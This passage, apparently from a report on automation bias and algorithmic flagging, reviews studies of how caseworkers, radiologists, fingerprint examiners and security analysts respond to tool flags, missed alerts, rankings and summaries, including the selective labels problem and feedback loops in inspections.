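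Some of the explanations were sound, because the tool used past records and not the current report, so its score did not reflect an injury a child had just suffered. Other explanations were mistaken. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but this tool did not use parents' criminal records. A caseworker who dismissed a score for a mistaken reason may still have been right about the family, but this can't be checked from the transcripts, which don't record what later happened to the children.

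Low agreement with a score can have causes other than aversion to the tool. The Douglas County tool estimates the chance that a child will leave home within two years, while caseworkers must decide whether a report needs an investigation now. A family already working with a social worker may be high-risk and still not need a second investigation. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar distinction in Allegheny County, where workers might trust the score as an estimate of risk without thinking it is enough to decide the case.

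A medical trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, provides clearer evidence of lost benefit. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions. The trial tested neither explanation, but it shows that people given a tool that outperforms them can still do worse than the tool alone.

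### Advice that fits a stereotype

Average rates of deference can hide differences in how often people follow a tool's advice depending on whom it is about. Selective adherence means that people follow the advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, including a stereotype about the person concerned.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed the idea and tested it in experiments. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports that these experiments found no general automation bias, but that participants were more likely to rely on an algorithm's negative assessment when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This result describes experimental participants and does not establish that working civil servants behave the same way.

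In an online hiring experiment, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 people to choose candidates for two jobs with the help of scores that seemed to come from an algorithm. Some participants received scores biased against applicants from an ethnic minority, others received unbiased scores, and everyone could edit the scores. About 60% of the people with biased scores had not noticed the bias when the researchers asked them directly.

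People given biased scores changed more of them than people given unbiased scores did. Some may have spotted individual scores that looked wrong without noticing the overall bias. People who relied less on the algorithm were more likely to notice the bias, and people with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss it. This last result is troubling if reviewers are meant to catch the tool's discrimination, because those who share its bias are the least likely to object.

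The benefits agency could have this problem without it showing in the overall figures. Suppose that half of the 260 wrong flags fall on claimants from group X and half on everyone else. If caseworkers follow 30% of the wrong flags on group X and 10% of the others, they wrongly cut 39 claims from group X and 13 from everyone else. An auditor who looked only at the total would find a 20% rate of commission errors and miss the difference between the groups.

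The Allegheny data, though, show little sign of selective adherence. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, investigations rose for both Black and white children after the tool was introduced, and slightly more for white children. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found no difference between racial or socioeconomic groups in how staff overrode the tool, and found that staff using the tool produced smaller disparities than the tool alone would have.

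### Possible causes of deference

People may follow a wrong flag because checking it takes work and accepting it takes almost none. Lyell and colleagues report earlier findings that people who verify more make fewer commission errors, which fits this explanation, although people who already distrust an alert presumably check it more. Saved effort can't be the full explanation, because in other experiments that Lyell and colleagues cite, some participants looked at all the information they needed to reject the advice but didn't take it in, and followed the advice anyway.

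People under time pressure should be more tempted to save effort, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. Lyell and colleagues tested something similar by interrupting students with a dose calculation and by giving them longer lists of medicines with more patient details. Students followed the false alert in 69.2% of simple scenarios, 59.5% of interrupted ones and 64.2% of complex ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. But being interrupted is different from facing a deadline, and students who worked without alerts missed about as many real errors in simple scenarios as in complex ones. The test was probably too mild to rule out an effect of severe time pressure.

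People might also defer because they think machines know better. The most direct test here is an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described by Sánchez, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent under both labels. People can therefore defer without any special faith in machines, though the physicians may have thought that both advisers knew more than they themselves did. That would fit the mammography results, in which the least experienced radiologists deferred most, but those radiologists may have differed from the others in more than experience.

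Anchoring is a different mechanism because it depends on when people see the advice, and it can affect even reviewers who don't particularly trust the tool. The Douglas County teams formed an opinion before they saw the score and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They seem to have anchored on their own judgement, but the study had no comparison group that saw the score first. Fogliato and colleagues report that experiments asking people to decide before seeing a recommendation have had mixed results.

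Reviewers may also follow a flag because they can then blame the tool if things go wrong, whereas they bear the responsibility alone if they override it. Dratsch, in comments published by RSNA, the radiology society behind the journal, said that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, but his experiment did not vary accountability. Skitka and colleagues studied this directly in 2000, but later researchers disagree about how to interpret the work. Fogliato and colleagues cite it as evidence that accountability to others reduces the bias, while Lyell and colleagues list work by Skitka's group on accountability among attempts that have had little success.

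The evidence only partly separates these causes. Gaube and colleagues isolated the effect of the adviser's label, and Lyell and colleagues isolated the effects of interruptions and complexity. The mammography experiment varied only whether the suggestion was right, so its results fit all five explanations.

### Which conditions predict deference

What reviewers could check, and how well they could check it, helps explain the large differences between these studies. Allegheny staff could open a family's original records on their own system and see history that the tool had counted as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access probably mattered, along with having time to use it. They also point out that the tool did not explain its scores, and that an explanation might have tempted staff to skip the records.

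Access to reliable information isn't enough by itself, since the medical students had a reliable drug reference one click away. The Allegheny workers had also made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to read the evidence, while the students were still learning to prescribe. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where a person can easily check its output, as when a radiologist looks at a marked spot on an image, and helps less where checking means redoing the whole diagnosis. He presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it fits the results fairly well.

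People are probably also more likely to follow a wrong flag when disagreeing requires approval or risks being overruled. Allegheny staff showed slight automation bias where they needed approval to decline a case, and in one Douglas County discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision because of the score. These examples don't prove that approval rules cause deference. In Allegheny, the rule applied only to cases with high scores, which staff had other reasons to investigate.

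Flags that warn of serious harm may be harder to dismiss. Both decisions that changed in Douglas County went from no investigation to some further action. In a larger trial of the same tool, caseworkers who had access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that caseworkers fear missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit. The medical students may have reasoned similarly when they left out a medicine that the system had flagged as dangerous, although leaving out a necessary medicine can also hurt a patient.

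On this evidence, an inexperienced reviewer is most likely to defer to a wrong flag when they see an alarming score before forming a view, can't easily check it, and need permission to disagree. An experienced caseworker who reads the file first and can consult the original records should be much harder to mislead. These predictions come from comparing studies that differ in many ways, so they are less certain than each study's own findings.

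Using the tool may also affect whether workers gain the experience that helps them correct it. The Allegheny workers had learned their job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would be as good at correcting it. Their data end in December 2017, about sixteen months after the tool came into use, which is too early to answer this.

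## What happens to the cases the tool does not flag?

A caseworker who follows a wrong flag has at least opened the file. The 60 wrong claims that the benefits tool misses each month look just like the other 9,540 unflagged ones, so whether they are caught depends mainly on whether anyone reads unflagged claims. In hospitals, somebody usually reads every scan, but may read it less carefully because the tool found nothing. In security centres, recruitment and many benefits offices, often nobody reads the unflagged cases, so a problem the tool misses goes undetected unless it is discovered some other way.

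### X-rays with a false "normal"

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, each at least a month apart. Half showed lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud as the result from an AI program. There was no such program, and one of the researchers had chosen the labels, 78 of them right and 12 wrong. Eight of the wrong labels were "Abnormal" on healthy X-rays, and four were "Normal" on X-rays that showed cancer.

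The labels stayed the same across the three AI sessions, but the presentation changed. In one session the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. In the third, they were told the results would stay in the file, and a box marked the suspicious area on each image labelled abnormal. One radiologist didn't believe the cover story, so the study's findings come from the other five.

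| Session | Cancers missed when the label was wrongly "normal" | Healthy patients sent for a CT when the label was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same images) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without the AI, the radiologists caught almost all of the four cancers. When the AI wrongly labelled the images "normal", they missed between a fifth and a third of them. The same people read the same images each time, so differences in skill can't explain the change. When the AI labelled images correctly, the radiologists were more accurate in all three AI sessions than without it.

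Telling radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the file made them somewhat more likely to agree when it wrongly called a case abnormal (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suppose that agreeing feels legally safer when the AI's finding is on record. Nobody could be sued over this experiment, so the effect might be larger in a hospital.

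Missed cancers on those four images fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04) when the flagged images had boxes, even though the four images had none. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged images and left more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the whole set three times, so practice or growing wariness of the AI could explain some of the improvement.

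All the figures on missed cancers come from very little data. Five radiologists each read four images per session, which makes 20 readings, so the apparent benefit of the box comes to two or three readings. The harm from the false label is better supported. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.4% to 16.0% without AI and 21.5% to 46.9% with the AI result kept on file, don't overlap.

Even so, four images can't represent lung cancers in general. Radiologists nearly always caught these cancers unaided, whereas real software probably misses many that people would miss too, so its misses would cause fewer additional errors by readers. Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than it would be in practice. Half of these patients had cancer, and people who often find something probably search harder than those who rarely do. The label was also an explicit "normal", and a reader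 may respond differently to an image with no mark.

Bernstein and colleagues describe an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that suggests a similar effect in harder cases. It used mammograms and an earlier generation of detection software. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers who had the software said cancer was present, compared with 46% in a separate group without it.

### Doctors who looked first

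A study of a real product found almost no such effect. Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, gave 18 doctors 312 chest X-rays, 59 of which showed lung cancer. The doctors first read each X-ray on their own and drew a box around anything suspicious. They then saw the software's output and could change their answer.

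The software missed about a third of the cancers. The doctors also missed most of these at first, marking them correctly in only 37 of some 360 readings. After seeing that the software had marked nothing, they withdrew one of those 37 correct marks. Overall, the share of cancers they caught rose from 49% to 60%.

When doctors saw the software's result probably explains much of the contrast with the Bernstein experiment. A doctor who has already drawn a box around a nodule can compare the software's result with a specific finding, while one who sees "normal" first may never find the nodule. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the doctors in the Ueda study knew that the software would check their work. If that made them search less carefully the first time, the study couldn't detect it, since they never read an X-ray without that backup.

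### Reassurance from a missing alert

In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) proposed the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low-risk score as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how often the system misses problems. They expect this tendency to grow as a system earns a good reputation, because people who trust its alerts more will also give more weight to the absence of one.

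They also argue that the harm is hard to trace. If a doctor misses a diagnosis after the software raised no alert, the incident report records the doctor's oversight without mentioning the software. This seems right, and it applies outside medicine. The benefits agency has an entry in somebody's file for each of the 260 wrong flags but none for the 60 misses.

Omission trust is only a proposal so far. Karraz and Shahin based it on a review of 52 publications and an imagined radiology department, and ran no experiment. The experiments by Bernstein and by Skitka, whose student participants missed events that their aid didn't prompt, come closest to testing it. Their results fit the idea, but they also fit the older account, in which automation bias causes both omission and commission errors. Karraz and Shahin can treat omission trust as separate because they define automation bias more narrowly,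 as over-reliance on a recommendation that is present.

The distinction matters if the two respond to different remedies, and Karraz and Shahin predict that they do. In their example, a hospital requires radiologists to record their own opinion before they see what the AI has flagged. The rule does not apply when there is no flag, so it does not protect patients whose nodules the AI missed. But this gap exists only because the hospital in their example limits the rule to flagged scans. The doctors in the Ueda study recorded an opinion on every X-ray, and they kept nearly all of the detections that the software had missed.

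In the benefits agency, one claim in 50 contains an error, but only one unflagged claim in 160 does, so it is reasonable for a caseworker to feel some reassurance and give unflagged claims a lighter check. She would be wrong to treat one in 160 as zero, or to rely on the figure without knowing which errors it covers. With tool A, which leaned towards overpayments, a missing flag lowers the chance of an overpayment from one in 100 to one in 960, but lowers the chance of an underpayment only from one in 100 to one in 192.

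### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people can work safely with unflagged cases comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the trial's design, in which no image was left to the software alone.

In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10, or that the software failed to score, had the standard two readers, and the rest still had one. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had instructions to turn on the software's marks on the image only at the end of their reading.

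*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all of the nearly 106,000 women in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years, so they include those the radiologists missed.

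| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI support wouldn't raise this rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. The trial did not show that AI support lowers the rate, because a difference this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*,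 has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, which is true of the counts but a stronger claim than the statistics support.

Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 80,000 women by score. In the AI group, 30,464 women had low-risk scores, from 1 to 7, and one radiologist read each of their examinations. These readings found six cancers, about one for every 5,000 examinations. If nobody had read those images, the radiologists would have avoided roughly two-thirds of their remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on values and staffing, much like the choice of a threshold.

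We can't tell from the trial whether low scores caused radiologists to miss other cancers. The software didn't score the women in the standard group, so we can't identify those who would have scored low and compare their results. The researchers hoped that a low score would make radiologists less inclined to recall a healthy woman and that a high score would make them look harder. The overall gain could hide some extra misses among low-scoring images.

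There is one weak hint of what such misses might look like. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers of nearly every type but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can look subtle on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the idea that AI scores these cancers low.

In earlier studies cited by Lång and colleagues, the software version used in the trial gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers. Under the trial's rules, more than half of these cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader. Newer software may not help much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial model and found that the newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening,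 up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figure stayed at about 45%.

Some interval cancers show no visible sign on the earlier screening images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. AI had scored 19 of them as low risk. The radiologists judged that 12 of those 19 had shown no sign at the time and that the other seven had shown at least a minimal sign, though signs are easier to see once you know the diagnosis.

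Of the trial's 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read mammograms alone. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could eventually lead radiologists to rely too much on the tool. A radiologist who has found only one cancer in 5,000 low-scoring mammograms has good reason to read them faster.

### Alerts that nobody reads

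One option is to stop reading the cases that the tool scores low. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* estimated the effect of doing this for the lower-scoring half of mammograms. Radiologists would have avoided 28% of their false positives and missed seven cancers, about 10% of the total. A panel of radiologists judged six of those seven clearly visible.

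Security teams have long had little choice but to let software remove some alerts before any analyst sees them. Software that monitors a network can raise tens of thousands of alerts a day, and nearly all of them are harmless. In their survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite a measurement from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. They describe filters that remove alerts, and also note that overloaded analysts already suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity. A filter's misses should therefore be compared with what analysts miss when they work this way, rather than with careful reading of every alert.

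In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models could do this first sorting. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a computer network under attack and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. For each alert, a system built on GPT-4.1 could search the surrounding records, and then had to pass the alert to an analyst or dismiss it. In many security centres, nobody looks at a dismissed alert again.

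The researchers compared five common ways of organising the model's work, from a single pass with a few searches to elaborate rounds of self-checking. The simplest method did best, dismissing 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%. Self-checking made the results worse. One method's review stage corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another's corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

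Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened or that the search looked in the wrong place, and none of the five methods had a step for checking which. Karraz and Shahin attribute the same mistake, treating an empty result as evidence that nothing is wrong, to doctors. The association doesn't prove that empty searches caused the dismissals, since some attacks may be harder to find records about.

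Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. With the same model and the same alerts, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. Two other components, one that challenges each proposed decision and one that judges the dispute, seem to have mattered less for misses. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the investigating component alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system, and the extra components mainly cut false alarms.

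The test gives limited evidence about attacks in general, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about web server errors. Those two rules produced no harmless alerts in this sample, so passing on every alert from them would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. This makes the failure of the five methods more striking, but it also means that the redesigned system succeeded mostly on one kind of attack. It missed all three alerts about a different kind of scanning and one of the two about an intruder gaining extra privileges. These numbers are tiny, but a security team would presumably regret missing these alerts most.

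### Rejected by every employer

An analyst who gets no alert about an attack may still notice it later by other means. An employer usually doesn't reconsider a job applicant its software has screened out, but the applicant can apply elsewhere. That option helps less when the next employer uses the same software. A 2026 study of about 4 million job applications, all screened by one vendor, found that some applicants were rejected everywhere they applied.

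Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants at the screening stage. If they decided independently, about one in 1,000 people who applied to all ten would be rejected by every one. If they all used the same score and cut-off, half would be. Each employer rejects the same share in both cases, so none could see the difference in its own figures.

Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes even without shared software. Ten recruiters working separately would all reject an applicant who lacked a required licence, so a few people would still be rejected everywhere. Measuring what a shared tool adds requires comparing the number of people rejected everywhere with the number expected if the employers had screened separately.

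Sharing a scoring rule among employers does the most harm when the rule is wrong. If it handles an unusual CV badly, the applicant loses every job that the rule screens for, rather than the one job they would lose if a single recruiter misread it. Nobody is likely to discover the mistake, because none of those employers finds out how the applicant would have performed.

### Outcomes recorded only where someone looked

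Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper, using bail as their main example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The court learns whether he would commit a crime or fail to appear only if she releases him, so its records show these outcomes only for released defendants. Judges also base their decisions partly on things that never enter the records, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom.

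For a flagging tool, the missing records are the outcomes of the cases it did not flag. The benefits agency knows which of the 400 claims that staff opened contained errors, but it has no outcomes for the other 9,600. If an analyst assumes that every claim without a known error is correct, she will count only 140 errors, all of them flagged. She will then report that the tool's recall is 100%, when it is actually 70%.

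The same records also make the existing tool look better than any rival. Suppose the agency uses tool A and tests tool B on last month's files. Each tool catches 140 real errors, and 100 of them are caught by both. The other 40 that tool B catches are underpayments in files nobody opened, so the records list them as correct claims.

| | True precision | Precision on tool A's records | True recall | Recall on tool A's records |
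|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 35% | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| Tool B | 35% | 25% | 70% | 71% |

Tool B looks clearly worse, and the agency keeps tool A. If it retrains tool A on these records, the new version learns to treat all 60 of the wrong claims that the old one missed as examples of correct ones. (Training a tool on whether reviewers approved of its flags inherits the same gap, since they can't approve or reject a flag that never appeared.)

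Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way round this, which they called contraction. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others and on courts assigning cases to them more or less at random. They start with the most lenient judge, whose records contain the most outcomes. From the people she released, the algorithm chooses some to detain, until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how often the people it would still release got into trouble with how often the people released by the stricter judge did.

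A benefits agency could use the same idea if two of its offices received similar claims but set different thresholds. An office that opened 1,000 files would find 180 errors, 40 of them after the 400th file. An office that stopped at 400 could conclude that its recall was at most 140 out of 180, or 78%. It still wouldn't know about the 20 errors that neither office reached.

MASAI mostly avoided this problem because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually. A doctor then diagnoses it, and the diagnosis enters a registry whether or not the software flagged the mammogram. The researchers could therefore count 82 and 93 interval cancers. No similar symptoms would lead anyone to record an underpaid benefit.

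### Two districts and an urn

When an agency uses its findings to decide where to look next, incomplete records can get worse over time. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) shows how this happens with software that sends police patrols to the districts where it predicts crime. The same model applies equally well to benefit inspectors.

An urn can represent the tool's data on two districts, A and B. It starts with ten balls for each district. Every morning, an agency draws a ball at random, which represents the tool's prediction of where errors are. The agency puts the ball back and sends an inspector to check one claim in that ball's district. If the inspector finds an error, the agency adds one more ball for that district.

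Let 11% of the claims in A contain errors and 10% of those in B. If p is the share of balls that belong to A, the next inspection finds an error in A with probability p × 0.11 and an error in B with probability (1 − p) × 0.10. The share of new balls that go to A is, on average,

0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p))

| A's share of inspections now | A's share of the next finds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
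| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

If both districts had the same number of inspections, A would produce 52.4% of the finds, which reflects the real difference between them. But those finds raise A's share of inspections above half, and the extra inspections produce still more finds in A. In every row, the figure on the right is higher than the one on the left, so A's share keeps rising slowly as long as B still gets some inspections. Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with the higher rate eventually takes almost all the inspections, however small the difference between the rates.

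The drift toward A can be very slow. Following the average path, A would need about 131,000 inspections to reach a share of 65%. If the rates were 20% and 10%, A would reach 90% after about 4,800. When districts are nearly equal, early luck matters more than the drift over any period an agency is likely to care about. If the two rates were identical, the first few dozen finds would determine where the split settled. Starting from ten balls each, one district would end up with more than 61% of inspections in close to a third of cases, purely by chance.

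Many tools concentrate inspections much faster than the urn does because they don't pick at random. Suppose the agency always sends its inspector to the district with more recorded errors. If the districts start with equal counts, the first error found determines where every later inspection goes. If that error is in B, the agency never learns that A has the higher rate. A ranked list that staff work through from the top is closer to this rule than to the urn.

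Ensign and colleagues also showed that reports from the public slow the drift but don't cancel it. Suppose that each day there is a 5.5% chance that a resident of A reports an error and a 5% chance that a resident of B does, and that each report adds a ball. A's share then settles at about 54.7%, still above the 52.4% that the real rates would justify. Public reports help only with problems that people report, and most overpayments go unreported.

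The remedy is to take account of how likely each inspection was. A find in a district that inspectors visit constantly says less than a find in one they rarely visit, so the agency should divide each find by the probability of the inspection that produced it. When A gets 75% of inspections, a find there adds 1/0.75 balls, or 1.33, and a find in B adds 1/0.25, or 4. The expected addition for A each day is then

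p × 0.11 × (1/p) = 0.11

and the same calculation for B gives 0.10. The p has cancelled out. Whatever the current split, new balls arrive in the ratio 11 to 10, and A's share settles at 52.4%.

Ensign and colleagues got the same result without adding fractions of a ball. After each find, the agency draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball belongs to the other district. A find in A therefore adds a ball with probability 1 − p, and a find in B adds one with probability p. New balls for A arrive at the rate p × 0.11 × (1 − p) and for B at the rate (1 − p) × 0.10 × p, so the ratio is again 11 to 10.

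The correction becomes less reliable as inspections become more uneven. If B received only 2% of them, each find there would count as 50, so chance variation in a single week could change the estimate a lot. A claim below a flagging tool's threshold normally has no chance of being inspected, so there are no findings to weight. The agency would first have to inspect at least a few unflagged claims at random.

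## How do ranking, wording and summaries affect the reviewer?

A caseworker can still make the wrong decision about an incorrect claim that reaches her through a flag or a random check. She may hurry because the file is low on her list, or rely on a summary that leaves out the one document that matters. Fingerprint examiners also work from ranked computer output, and a study of their casework tested, under unusually realistic conditions, whether a case's place on a list changes people's conclusions about it.

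### Fingerprint examiners and a rearranged list

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) can search millions of stored prints and return a list of candidates, with the most similar first. An examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether a candidate's place on the list affects the examiner's conclusion.

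Twenty-three working examiners each received 160 crime-scene prints. Half the prints came with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20, for 2,400 comparisons per examiner and 55,200 in total. About half the lists contained the true match, and its position varied between examiners. The comparisons arrived as part of normal casework, and the examiners didn't know they were in a study, so they had no reason to be more careful than usual.

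| Position of the true match | Share of matches missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

A miss here means the examiner either ruled out the true match or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners missed matches in last place about as often as matches in first place, and the differences between positions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

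Position did affect how long examiners spent on the true match, and they spent the most time on it when it came first. Shorter comparisons were associated with more misses, especially when the match was lower on the list (p = 0.007 for the difference). Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners miss more matches in low positions because they spend less time on them. The table gives little support for that conclusion. Examiners also chose how long to spend, so they may have given up quickly on poor prints that they would have misjudged anyway.

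The examiners wrongly declared a match 49 times, about once in every 1,100 comparisons. In 37 of these cases, they had matched two or more candidates on the same list, which can't be right and may have been a clicking error. With or without those 37, the false matches were concentrated in the first two places on the list.

The software puts the most similar prints at the top of the list, so an examiner fooled by a resemblance would make most mistakes near the top even if nobody had told him the ranking. Mistakes there are therefore not clear evidence that people trust the top of a list. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners made some false matches when the true match was further down the same list. That doesn't settle the question, because a lookalike can fool an examiner whether or not the true match is also present, and if the false match is in first place, the true one has to be below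 it.

Their second experiment, with new prints, helps a little more to separate the effect of rank from that of resemblance. The researchers shuffled the candidates on some lists, so that rank no longer reflected similarity. With lists of 10, examiners made more false matches when the order was shuffled (p = 0.025). Resemblance alone wouldn't explain that, since shuffling doesn't change which prints are on the list. But lists of 20 showed no clear difference, and the whole experiment produced only 31 false matches. Shuffling also seemed to increase misses (p = 0.004), but a third experiment found no such effect (p = 0.57).

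Good evidence shows that a high rank attracts attention, but the evidence that it changes conclusions is weaker. The effect could be larger elsewhere, because these examiners had to compare every candidate even after finding a match. Some laboratories let examiners stop at the first match, and a caseworker with a ranked list stops when she runs out of time.

A ranked list also doesn't show how many records were searched to produce it. Suppose one unrelated fingerprint in a million looks as similar to the crime-scene print as the top candidate's does. If police already suspected that person for other reasons, the resemblance is strong evidence. If they found him only by searching the prints of 20 million people, about 20 innocent people would match just as well. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid train bombings after a database search. He was fourth on the list,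 so a top ranking can't explain the mistake. Dror and Wertheim point instead to the remarkable similarity of the two prints, which investigators could find only because the system searched tens of millions of prints.

### The order of search results

Experiments on web searches have found much larger effects. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, using election-related results ranked to favour one candidate. Undecided voters' preferences shifted by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in an earlier experiment. The shift was smaller when the researchers alerted people to the bias. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found similar shifts on topics other than elections. Robert Epstein worked on the original research and both replications, so confirmation from an unconnected team would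 be stronger evidence.

The difference from the fingerprint study isn't too surprising, because someone searching the web can stop reading after two or three results, so the order affects which evidence they see. The voters also had no strong opinion to begin with and no correct answer to find. A caseworker choosing which files to open is like the person searching, but once she has opened a file and must read all of it, she is more like the examiner.

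### Scores and labels

Fingerprint software also displays a similarity score beside each candidate. In their second and third experiments, Dror and Wertheim raised the highest scores and lowered the lowest on some lists without changing the prints, which nearly isolates the effect of stated confidence. On these lists, the odds of missing a true match were 16% lower in one experiment and 9% lower in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a drop of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth, so the scores may still have had a moderate effect. In the third experiment, examiners did spend longer on candidates with higher scores.

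A word can sound like a conclusion, while a raw score of 2,900 probably means little to most people. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, false "Normal" labels led radiologists to miss many more cancers than they did with no label. The experiment doesn't show whether "low suspicion" would have done less harm than "normal".

A label can mislead even when the tool works as designed. Suppose the benefits tool displays "high risk" on all 400 claims it flags. In the earlier threshold table, 90 of the 150 highest-scoring claims (60%) contained errors, compared with 50 of the other 250 (20%). A caseworker who starts at the top of the list will learn that most "high risk" claims contain errors. If she expects the same of the remaining claims, she'll be too suspicious of them.

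Marks on an image can also mislead, because they don't show which diseases the software checked for. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, studied a Danish eye clinic where AI outlines possible signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The doctors worked faster with the outlines but also found them deceptive, because the software doesn't check for glaucoma or tumours. An eye with no outlines can look healthy when the software has checked it for only one disease. The findings come from seven interviews and three observation sessions, so they identify a risk but don't measure how often it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

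### Three accurate summaries of one claim

A summary gives the tool's designer many more choices than a score does. For example, a claim file might contain nine relevant facts, all true, when the summary has room for only three.

| | What the summary contains | Decision it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | The employer reported $500 more for March than the claimant declared. He sent in a payslip nine days late. The agency recovered an overpayment from him two years ago. | Investigate an overpayment |
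| Summary B | The claimant received $500 of back pay in March, which the rules don't count as income. He phoned to report it the day it arrived. A clerk's typing error caused the overpayment two years ago. | Pay the claim as it stands |
| Summary C | The claim form lists one child. A school letter says a second child has lived with the claimant since January. A second child raises the payment by $100 a month. | Raise the payment |

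A caseworker who read the whole file would raise the payment by $100. If she read only summary A, she would reasonably suspect the claimant of hiding income. An auditor who checked every sentence against the file would find nothing false in any of the three summaries. Counting missing facts wouldn't distinguish the summaries either, since each leaves out six of the nine facts.

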